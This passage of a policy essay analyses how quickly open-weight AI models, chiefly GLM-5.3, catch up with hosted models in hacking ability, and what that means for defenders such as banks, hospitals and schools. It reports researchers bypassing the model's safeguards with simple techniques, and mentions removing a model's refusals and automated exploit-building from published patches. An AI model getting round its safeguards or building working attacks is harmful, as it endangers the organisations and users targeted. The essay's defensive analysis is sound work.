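Another limit of all these figures is that they give the age of the hosted model an open one has just matched, while a bank wants to know when an open model will match today's best hosted model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating them.

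### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
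| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the leading hosted models at finding flaws but was still well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. It was much closer to Mythos Preview, which was four months old. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

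Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and two months later Z.ai was able to more than double the model's score on building attacks. This is uncomfortably close to Toner's fear about models that people have already downloaded. A criminal gang has neither Z.ai's computers nor its staff, but a government's hackers might have enough of both to attempt something similar in secret, and others would not learn of it from a public release.

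Z.ai started with selected security partners and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

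Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of August seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* pointed out that his post linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman told organisations to start scanning their systems with AI at once. OpenAI sells tools for this, though he said competitors' tools would do.

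On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (summarised in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Z.ai published the weights the next evening.

The licence lets anyone run, fine-tune and sell services based on GLM-5.3. Only companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to outside customers, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That condition might affect a large cloud company, but it doesn't stop a criminal who rents a server. Hardware is a more effective barrier, because the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card has, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small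 enough for such cards caught up with the best hosted models within a year, so amateurs at home may get this ability some months after organised groups do.

### What two weeks could achieve

Two weeks is long enough to test a model. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, while it was available only as a hosted model, and published their findings on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2's. But K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone worried about K3 could therefore read a fairly reassuring independent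 result before the release became irreversible.

The independent assessments of GLM-5.3 came too late to persuade Z.ai to wait longer before releasing the weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both reports can still help defenders decide what to repair first.

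Z.ai also wanted the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but they remained weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone with the hardware can repeat their tests on GLM-5.3.

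Two weeks is far too short to repair the world's software. By the time of the announcement, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used Z.ai's model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. They had publicly disclosed 53 and were keeping 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Some of the secret flaws may already have had patches. But at Project Glasswing's average of two weeks per patch, a maintainer who heard of a serious flaw on 14 August would have finished the patch on about the day the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it.

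That last delay has become more dangerous. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before users receive them in an update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so software makers now have a strong reason to get updates to users within days.

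Some useful work can be done in two weeks. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and within about 15 minutes it found 13 weaknesses, including a setting that let other people forge emails from him. It fixed them in about an hour. But a hospital has hundreds of connected systems and can't switch them off to see what breaks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

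Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, five or six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is somewhat reassuring, but the period is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

Defenders also had more time to prepare than the two weeks of Z.ai's delay. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so defenders had almost five months' notice that this kind of ability existed, and the delay lengthened that time by about a tenth. Most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview during those months, but they could have started on the many improvements that don't require it.

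### A worked example

Whether five months is enough depends on how fast an organisation can act. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank takes one month to notice a new danger and six more to repair its software and retrain its staff, for a total of seven. A school system might need a month to notice and two years to change its practice, or 25 months in all.

| Gap before open weights | Bank that needs 7 months | School system that needs 25 months |
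|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months late | 21 months late |
| 7 months | Just in time | 18 months late |
| 10 months | 3 months to spare | 15 months late |

The bank would have been safe with the longest gap that AISI measured in 2025. With the shortest gap from July 2026, it would be exposed for three months. If the developer of the open model then waited two weeks, as Z.ai did, the bank would still be exposed for two and a half months. The bank could avoid the three months of exposure by halving its response time, or by acting on a reliable forecast that came three months before the hosted model. Toner's emphasis on forecasting looks sensible, since persuading every developer to wait another three months seems harder.

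The length of the gap hardly matters for the school system, which adapts more than a year too late in every case. Schools, courts and legislatures took years to adjust to ChatGPT. The gap mainly protects organisations that can act within months, such as software companies and well-run banks. Slower institutions need measures that don't depend on a particular model, such as supervised writing in class.

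The table also applies only if dangers arrive one at a time. Suppose a new one appears every three months and the bank's only security team needs six months to deal with each. After a year the team has dealt with at most two of the four, and the backlog keeps growing however long each gap is. This is a small-scale example of the very fast progress that Toner fears.

### Work that has to wait for the weights

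Much of the bank's response can begin while the ability exists only in hosted models. Brockman's list of first steps includes scanning anything that faces the internet, working through known flaws and checking new code before it goes live. He also advises using vetted access to practise on old security alerts, so that a team under attack isn't using the tool for the first time. Other measures, such as phoning a supplier who writes with new bank details, need no model. The buffer helps with all of these, and the bank gains by starting on the first day.

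The gap doesn't help with work that needs the new open model's weights. Until the weights are published, outsiders can't find out how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals or trains it on malware. Researchers can't study its activations, and a hospital that processes records inside a closed network can't run it there. Defenders who need the weights start on the same day as attackers, whether the gap lasted four months or ten.

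A security team can do some of the groundwork with an older model. It could buy the server, train its staff and collect labelled examples using GLM-5.2, then switch to the next version's weights when they come out. GLM-5.3 has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.2, so the same server could probably run both. Developers can also do part of the testing themselves before they publish a model, as OpenAI did when it trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible.

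A longer gap puts these defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital that isn't allowed to send records to an outside company has to investigate a break-in with the best model it can download. If that model is ten months behind hosted models instead of four, the hospital is worse equipped against any attacker who has found a way around a hosted model's filters.
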